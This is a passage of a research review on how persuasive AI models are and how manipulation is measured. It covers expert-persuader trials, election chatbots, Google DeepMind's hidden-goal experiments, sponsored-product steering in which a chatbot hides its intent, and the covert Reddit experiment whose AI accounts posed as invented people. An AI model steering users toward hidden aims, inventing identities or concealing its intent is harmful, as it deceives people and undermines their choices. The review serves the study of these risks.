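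Chen, Kalla and Le had a model judge rate ten persuasive strategies in each of their 4,790 conversations. They found, however, that heavier use of sources and numbers had no relationship with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest relationship. The researchers caution that these are only correlations. A model may well suggest a petition because the person has already started to agree with it. The finding doesn't directly contradict that of the British researchers, because they counted claims, while the model judge rated how prominent the evidence was.

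A persuasion effect doesn't measure how people were persuaded, so a model that argues from evidence may appear to persuade rationally even when a third of that evidence is wrong. Participants' impressions are little help in detecting this. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

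### Models against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. It compares models released up to early 2026 with some of the best human persuaders the researchers could find. Participants talked by text with either a model or a person, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

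The first experiment used ten British policy issues. The human persuaders were ordinary volunteers, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters could choose their issues, research them beforehand and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The models still shifted people's opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did.

For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what that AI would have written at key moments. They also added a handicapped AI, which had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

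| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Handicapped AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

Coached debaters matched the handicapped AI but not the unrestricted one. The handicap reduced checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, which supports the idea that models win by supplying more information. However, the AI's effect fell by only 4.2 points, when the British rate of 0.30 points per claim implies that removing 25 claims should have reduced it by 7.5. Later claims probably add less than earlier ones. The handicap also shortened and slowed the AI's messages, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered.

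In the third experiment, the models were compared with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's opinions by 6.9 points relative to a control group that had a neutral chat, and the models moved them 5.9 points further. The AI conversations therefore had an effect of nearly 13 points compared with a neutral chat, but about 6 points compared with a professional.

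Some of the rules favoured the models. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. The researchers set these rules to stop people from using AI-written messages, but accept that they may have slowed the humans down. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers would probably have done better. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the results don't show that a model could out-persuade a friend or a family doctor.

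*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 estimates from seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between models and people. The average advantage for models was 0.02 standard deviations, which is half a point on a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25. On the same scale, the six-point lead over the debaters would be 0.24 standard deviations.

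The average was near zero, but the estimates varied widely in both directions. About 76% of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce. The studies covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks from short vaccination messages to live conversations about quiz questions. Some measured changes of opinion, and others asked how effective a message seemed. The type of model, the subject and whether the study used messages or conversations together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, though none of these factors was statistically significant alone. With only 12 estimates, several factors combined can fit well by luck, so the 82% is weak evidence about which of them mattered. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is of little use for judging the models in the expert study.

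### Campaign advertisements and elections

If the concern is that political campaigns will use chatbots, an advertisement is a more natural comparison than a debater. Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with an advertisement in the first of their two experiments, which together had 19,145 participants. On immigration, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points relative to an unrelated video. Conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 points on average.

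The evidence on their other issue, the minimum wage, is less direct. A technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers borrowed an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier study of their own. Reweighting it to match the new participants lowered it to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the models. The two groups of participants differed only slightly, so it is a little worrying that the adjustment removed more than a third of the advertisement's effect. Without the adjustment, the models would still have been ahead, but by about 4 points instead of nearly 8. The second experiment had no advertisement group, so the direct evidence that models beat advertisements comes from one video about one issue.

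The comparison also depends on whether we measure the effect per exposure or per minute. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, which take much longer to read and answer than a short video takes to watch. The models' effect on opinions about immigration was 1.5 times the video's, so if the conversation took more than 1.5 times as long, the video had the larger effect per minute. Advertisements also work on people who would never agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

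In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues applied the standard design to the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences between the candidates, and Lin and colleagues report that the change was larger than video advertisements typically produce. Chen, Kalla and Le object that the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants and settings, so they included an advertisement in their own study.

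Lin and colleagues also tested the role of evidence by forbidding the model to use facts, and concluded that facts made it more persuasive. But Chen, Kalla and Le point out that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models in the election experiments spread inaccuracies unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

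### How long the effects last

Most experiments measure opinions straight after the conversation, when the effect is largest. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect in their election experiments remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited much longer. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of their participants rated the same policy issues again. The models' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The models' effect was still detectably larger than the humans', but the difference had shrunk to 1.5 points.

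These results suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. After one month, 39% of the effect remained. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion every month, less than 0.01% (0.39^10) would have remained after ten months, whereas about 15% did. The comparison is rough, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants, but it shows that an evaluator can't simply extend a one-month result to a year.

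Measuring opinions months after a single conversation also doesn't show how months of conversations would affect them. If someone discusses politics with the same assistant every week, each conversation might renew the effect of the last, or the person might stop paying attention to the assistant's arguments. Participants in the expert study could return for several sessions, but within each experiment every session was about a different issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

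### Paid participants who may guess the purpose

Participants in these experiments are paid to take part, and they may give a chatbot more attention than they would outside the study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reply that people in the British experiments could have left after two turns and still received their full fee, yet conversations lasted seven turns on average. This shows that people will continue a political conversation once they have started it, but not that they would start one without being paid. Both teams acknowledge that long conversations may be hard to obtain outside a survey.

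A more serious objection is that participants may guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. If a chatbot has just argued for more social housing and the same question appears again, they can easily work out which answer would count as a success. The control group can't correct for this, because nobody has tried to persuade its members. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, although this could also have made them more resistant.

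Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues answer that people who were merely being polite would have no reason to keep their new opinion for months. That is a good argument that politeness doesn't explain the whole effect, but only 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, so it could still explain part of what disappeared. The difference between the models' effect and the human experts' effect is easier to trust than either effect alone. Participants in both groups had just heard arguments for the same position, so any wish to please should have raised their ratings by similar amounts.

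### Opinions and donations

People also have little to lose by changing an answer in a survey. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues addressed this in their fourth experiment by measuring donations. The 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a model that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

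The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p relative to the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3p. The researchers therefore describe Claude as more than three times as effective. This ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5p and 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is estimated more precisely, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers on donations.

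For this experiment, the researchers replaced the information prompt from the opinion experiments with an instruction for Claude to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Earlier research had found that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. An evaluator who finds the best prompt for changing opinions may therefore underestimate how well the model could change behaviour.

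The donation result is still the strongest evidence here that models can change what people do as well as what they say, but the sums were tiny. By comparison, AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Those donors also gave their own money, while the participants gave part of a bonus they had just received.

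## Experiments on manipulation with human participants

An honest chatbot and a manipulative one can change people's opinions by the same amount, so experiments on manipulation have to measure something besides that change.

### What to measure besides a change of opinion

Suppose our saver agrees to move her pension after talking to the provider's chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot manipulated her, an evaluator would look at what it wrote, for instance whether it invented a deadline. The evaluator would also ask whether she realised that it was promoting the provider's own fund, whether that fund suits her worse than her old one, and whether she stands by her decision after learning the chatbot's instructions. Experiments usually measure only some of these.

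A person may recognise manipulation and give in anyway, so *AI Watchdog* (2026), a protocol for testing warnings about manipulative chatbots, records recognition and compliance separately. Participants flag suspicious messages as they read, and afterwards rate how much manipulation they think there was. The researchers also record whether participants go along with what the chatbot is steering them towards. Asking people to flag messages probably makes them more alert, so they may notice more than an ordinary user would.

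### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest experiment on manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). The researchers ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country, and assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In "explicit steering", they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In "non-explicit steering", they also gave it a hidden goal but didn't ask for the cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group turned over information cards that argued for one side.

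The outcomes in each domain were a belief, a free commitment, and a decision about money. On policy, participants rated their support for a proposal such as funding high-speed rail instead of local transport. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three pounds or dollars. In finance, they divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to consult a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their strategy. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, and could ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

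The researchers counted a view as flipped if it started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and crossed 50. If it started at 50 or on the model's side, it counted as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. These thresholds lose information about how far views moved, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a success but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

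The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31 | 46* | 49* |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55* | 56* |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34 | 39* | 40* |
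| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: choice flipped | 35 | 62* | 65* |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17 | 42* | 49* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60* | 62* |
| Health: preference flipped | 46 | 41 | 55* |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58 | 50* | 59 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

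The model had its largest effects in finance. With manipulative instructions, the odds ratio for a flipped view was 3.44 in finance (95% interval 2.63 to 4.51), 2.10 on policy and 1.42 in health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, also reports that the AI was least effective in health.

That ranking depends on how persuasive the cards were. With manipulative instructions, the model flipped more people on health (55%) than on policy (49%), but the health cards were also unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues presented them as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. If the health cards had flipped only 35% of people, as the finance cards did, the odds ratio for health would have been about 2.3, slightly above the one for policy.

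Safeguards may also have held the model back. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health made it follow its instructions rigidly and argue less engagingly. In the condition with only a hidden goal, participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 on health and 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive on health. It also strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. The health results may therefore be a better measure of this release of Gemini than of what a model without those safeguards could do.

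None of the outcomes shows that anyone ended up worse off. In the finance task, participants learned that the pound they staked could double, stay the same or halve. If these results were equally likely, the stake would return £1.17 on average, so staking the pound could be sensible. Asking for an adviser might protect people from a bad decision. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" instead of manipulative efficacy because a conversation could contain both sound arguments and manipulative cues, and either might have changed someone's mind.

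### Differences between countries

All twelve outcomes differed between at least two of the countries. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments and give up money, but their views strengthened less often.

Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that evaluators should test a model in each place where people may use it. However, their comparisons between countries combined the chatbot and card conditions instead of estimating the model's effect in each country. Indian participants might sign more petitions than British ones in both conditions, even if the chatbot had the same effect in both countries. The topics also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies and gig work, while British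 participants considered rail and private schools. To show that a model manipulates people more effectively in India, an evaluator would have to measure how much more the chatbot influenced people than the cards did there, and compare that with the same measure elsewhere.

### Whether manipulative cues predict success

The cue rates, 30.3% of replies when the model had manipulative instructions and 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated their model judge only on that subject. For the validation, they collected 5,401 labels on 499 replies. On a small sample of difficult replies, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than expected by chance (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

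The judge probably rarely flags neutral text by mistake. When the researchers had the model help a simulated participant reach a decision, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies. The judge could be wrong more often about honest but one-sided arguments, which look more like manipulation. The model used far more cues with simulated participants than with people. Its rates in simulation were 64.5% under manipulative instructions and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Measuring propensity only in simulated conversations would have roughly doubled the estimate.

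A threefold difference between replies becomes smaller between people. Every participant had at least five exchanges with the model. If each reply had an independent chance of containing a cue, the share of five-reply conversations with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37% with only a goal, and 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84% with manipulative instructions.

Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. But many people in the goal-only condition would still have encountered a cue, which makes it harder to detect a difference in outcomes.

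Across the three domains, manipulative instructions worked detectably better than goal-only instructions on three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened choices in finance and both belief outcomes in health. They also had slightly higher estimates on eight of the other nine outcomes and tied on the last. Several outcomes come from the same people, so these are not twelve separate tests, but the pattern fits a small benefit from manipulative instructions better than no benefit. The cause is uncertain because the goal-only instructions also forbade deception, so the two versions of the model may have differed in honesty as well as in cues.

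People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. None of the eight cues that Google DeepMind counted was significantly related to what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. To find out whether the cues themselves affected people's views, an experimenter would have to choose at random which cue the model uses. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, reports that appeals to authority had the strongest effect of the manipulative framings it tested and that people recovered from them most slowly. Google DeepMind's eight cues do not include appeals to authority.

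*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found an even weaker link between manipulative language and changes of belief. The researchers had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the person dependent on it, or benign. The researchers scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation. Eight of the nine scores correlated between −0.05 and 0.04 with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated at 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

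These low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Shen and colleagues compared the scores with the absolute size of each change. A person who moved ten points away from the hidden aim counted the same as one who moved ten points towards it. Ratings also drift between the two measurements whatever the chatbot writes, and this drift adds to the absolute change. The result does show that an evaluator can't use these detectors to estimate efficacy, but it doesn't show whether manipulative language helps a model achieve its aim.

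### Hidden goals in shopping and personal advice

A model with a hidden goal may not need instructions on how to manipulate people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested this on 233 people in scenarios about purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a fitness tracker with a low price and an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version was neutral, one had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies.

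This design measures harm more directly than Google DeepMind's, because the researchers decided in advance which option was best. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases when the model had the hidden goal, 60% when it also had the list of strategies, and 28% with the neutral version (the paper's abstract gives 36%). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. Most participants still found the manipulative versions helpful. In the purchase scenarios, signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13% of those who talked to the manipulative version without the list and 29% of those who talked to the one with it.

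Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal can be enough without sophisticated tactics. However, the instructions for the second version also told the model to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The comparison was also small, with about 38 people in each purchase group making three decisions each. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative versions is about 13 percentage points either way, so the researchers could have missed a ten-point effect of the list of strategies in either direction.

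*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports shopping experiments in which people made a choice they believed was real. The 2,012 participants picked an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured.

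| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same as the third, but told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

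A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did little better than the search page. A chatbot instructed to promote them more than doubled their share, and labels reduced its effect by an amount that chance could explain. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive but harder to detect. An evaluator who looked only for the largest effect would therefore have missed the version that users were least likely to notice.

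Salvi and colleagues also analysed the conversations and found that participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. These are associations, since the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random. Neither tactic is among the eight cues that Google DeepMind counted, so a judge that scanned for those cues could have found no manipulation in many of these conversations.

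Participants could exchange their book for a dollar both before and after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. This tests whether people stand by a decision once they know how it came about. Between 30% and 39% kept the book at first, with no significant differences between conditions. After the disclosure, the share fell by about 5 points in the three conditions with a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. In the search condition it fell by about one point. Salvi and colleagues interpret the fact that most people kept their choice as a sign of genuine conviction. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books may have been as good as the others and people may have had little to regret.

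### What the models knew about the participants

In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model learned about participants only from what they wrote in the conversation, so the result mainly applies to manipulation of strangers. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The experiment involved neither a known vulnerability nor significant harm.

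Sabour and colleagues gave every version of their model, including the neutral one, the participant's scores on a ten-question personality test. This makes the setting more realistic, but it means the experiment can't show what effect the scores had. They also found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful financial choices, though the evidence is modest because they tested many traits on a small sample. If the finding holds, a manipulator could use personal data to select susceptible people instead of tailoring messages to them. An experiment that randomly assigns profiles to messages would not detect that use.

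Shen and colleagues varied whether the model received a profile of the participant's demographics, values and personality. They also asked four language models to predict how much the conversation would sway each participant, with and without some of this information. The extra information hardly improved the predictions. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.46 without the profile and 0.45 with it. General traits seem to reveal little about who will be swayed in a particular conversation, much as they added little to the effect of political messages. But such a profile could leave out the fact that matters, such as a secret debt.

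### Deliberative polls as a standard of legitimate influence

All these experiments need some way to tell good influence from bad. Sabour and colleagues decided which option was best, but nobody can do that for a disputed policy. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't require deciding which opinion is correct. It compares the changes of opinion that a chatbot causes with those that occur in a deliberative poll.

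In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions on an issue and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the same questions again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who change their minds this way mostly do so for reasons they endorse. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls across many issues, that counts in its favour. If it moves opinion in a different direction, researchers should investigate why.

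The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting reform, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans then discussed one group of proposals with one of six models or, in the control group, talked about travel. Unlike the models in the experiments above, these were told only to act as discussion partners. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This held for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), but not in the control group.

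The chatbots didn't reproduce every effect of deliberation. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale in the polls, but barely changed (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, but didn't test this.

The standard has a serious weakness as a test for manipulation, because it compares where opinions end up and not how they got there. A chatbot that frightened people into supporting a carbon tax would score well if a deliberative poll had also raised support for one. An honest chatbot could score badly if it told people a relevant fact that had emerged since the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot and a poll may shift opinions in the same direction for different reasons, and they advise developers not to train models towards the standard. It is better suited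 to detecting a bias across many topics, such as a consistent push towards the developer's interests, than to judging one conversation. It also works only for questions on which somebody has run a deliberative poll, which excludes our saver's pension.

### What researchers cannot ethically test

The cases that worry people most involve a vulnerable person with a lot to lose, who is influenced for months without knowing it. No ethics committee should let researchers create such a case. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, and King adds that behaviour in their controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from milder cases to the worst ones.

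Researchers usually protect participants by keeping the stakes small or imaginary. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme subjects and warn that their data may underestimate manipulation where more is at stake. Such experiments could also overestimate it, because someone who gives in over an e-book might seek advice before moving her savings. Even small changes in the stakes can matter. When Salvi and colleagues offered two dollars as the alternative to the book in a pilot, nearly everyone took the money, whereas about a third kept the book when the offer was one dollar.

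Researchers also screen participants. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, and asked the rest to imagine themselves in somebody else's situation. This protects participants, but it leaves out the people and circumstances for which manipulation is most dangerous. Manipulation could affect the excluded people more than it affected the average volunteer.

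Another protection is a debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception afterwards. Google DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. But a debriefing prevents researchers from observing how long hidden influence would have lasted. To measure that, they have to postpone the debriefing and leave people misled for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, a chatbot shifted the moral judgements of 53 people who didn't know that it was trying to, and the shift was larger two weeks later than on the day. In the political experiments, by contrast, effects faded. The study needs repeating because it had so few participants, but each repetition would risk changing more people's moral views without their knowledge.

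The remaining option is to measure a harmless proxy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that reveals manipulative tactics, measures shifts in belief as a sign of manipulation because researchers must avoid probes that cause lasting harm. This makes experiments possible, but it brings back the original difficulty that a shift in belief may have an honest cause. Counting manipulative cues avoids that difficulty, but the counts have been poor predictors of what people later believe or do.

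Extrapolating to higher stakes would be less of a guess if the evaluator varied the stakes within ethical limits, for example by giving different groups £1, £5 and £20 to lose. If the model's effect shrank steadily as the sum grew, that would be some reason to expect a smaller effect at higher stakes. But extrapolating to a £100,000 pension would mean assuming that the trend holds up to a sum 5,000 times larger than any tested.

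## Evidence from real use outside experiments

The participants in the election experiments had signed up through gig-work platforms, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). A voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign hasn't signed up for it. The evidence from ordinary life is patchy, but most of it suggests far less influence than the experiments do. The main exception is an experiment on people who didn't know they were taking part.

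### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Their unreviewed draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the replies, assigned to posts at random. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third version used GPT-4o, trained further on replies that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style.

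For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and a model judge picked one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner about 15 minutes later. The percentiles in the table compare each version's success rate with those of individual forum users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. "Experts" are users who had also earned at least 30 deltas.

| Replies | Earned a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
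|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% (13 to 25) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 17% (12 to 23) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Trained on successful replies | 9% (5 to 14) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 3% (2 to 3) | | |

Using inferred traits to personalise replies made little visible difference. Personalised and generic replies differed by one point, but if the posts were split evenly between the versions, the margin of error on that gap is about eight points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

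The models' advantage over human commenters is large, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and the researchers left out the 583 of 1,061 posts that had since been deleted. If stubborn posters were more likely to delete, the remaining posts would overstate the models' success. But even if no deleted post would have produced a delta, the success rate of the generic and personalised replies would be about 8%, more than twice the human baseline, assuming deletions were equally common for every version of the replies.

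A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of the forum, distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who qualify it and those who only concede a good point. In a thread that the Zurich draft uses as an example, someone who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards a delta to a comment that raised factors they had ignored, but they may still want the higher pay.

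### The ethical breach

The forum's users had not consented to the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The draft states that a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, so a person must have approved the invented identities.

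The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. The moderators complained to the university and objected that the team had switched to personalised replies without further ethical review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers then dropped their plan to publish, so the results have not been peer reviewed.

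The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A reply about sexual assault may persuade because of its argument or because the reader believes a survivor wrote it. Fraudsters and propagandists would tell similar lies, so the experiment may be a fair model of dishonest use. But it doesn't show how persuasive the models' arguments would have been without the false identities.

### OpenAI's test on the same kind of posts

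The moderators pointed to OpenAI's offline test as a more ethical way to study the question. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explains that the company collected posts from the forum and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators who had not written the posts rated each reply from 1 to 5. The model's percentile is the probability that a random reply by the model is rated higher than a random human reply.

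OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) puts GPT-4o at about the 78th and compares this with the 98th percentile from the live experiment. Linch takes the gap as some evidence that ordinary tests fail to bring out what models can do. The gap would also matter for safety decisions, because OpenAI treated anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman and reported that no model had reached that level.

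But the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared replies with replies, while the Zurich team compared a success rate with the success rates of individual users. We can apply OpenAI's definition to the Zurich results by treating a delta as a high rating and splitting ties evenly. With success rates of 17% for generic replies and 3% for people, the probability that the model's reply does better is

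(0.17 × 0.97) + ½ × (0.17 × 0.03 + 0.83 × 0.97) = 0.57.

The same replies that reached the 98th percentile among users would be at the 57th percentile on this measure. That figure is low partly because most replies earn no delta, which creates many ties, so it doesn't mean that the live replies were worse than those in OpenAI's test. But because the percentile depends on the measure, readers can't treat the gap between 78 and 98 as 20 points of hidden ability.

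The tests differed in other ways. OpenAI's human replies had all persuaded someone, whereas the Zurich baseline included every direct reply to a post, most of which had not persuaded the poster. The Zurich system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B alongside GPT-4o, picked the best of 16 drafts, and could invent a life story. OpenAI's evaluators judged whether a reply seemed persuasive, while Reddit posters reported whether it had changed their minds.

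### Chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns in the United States used chatbots to text voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for Democrats, reported 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts (about 1.2%). One of its partners said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. These numbers come from a campaign and a vendor, and they measure attention rather than changes of opinion.

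The few people who replied sometimes revealed a lot. The same partner described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. Campaigns can read these transcripts, so they could learn private context about the voters who engage, of a kind that evaluators rarely give a model.

Voters also ask election questions of chatbots that no campaign controls. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University, gives estimates that 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey words the question. The researchers had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated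 the answers for political slant, with no indication of whether memory had been on.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit studied personalisation in ordinary use, with context that built up naturally, but it measured only the answers and not their effect on readers. An answer that leans towards what someone already believes would probably reinforce the belief, whereas most experiments test whether a model can reverse it.

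Some campaigns try to influence these answers indirectly. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in Colorado who found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on an election information website. An evaluation that tests only what a model does when told to persuade would miss this kind of influence, because the chatbot may just be repeating what a campaign has published.

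### Influence operations and fraud

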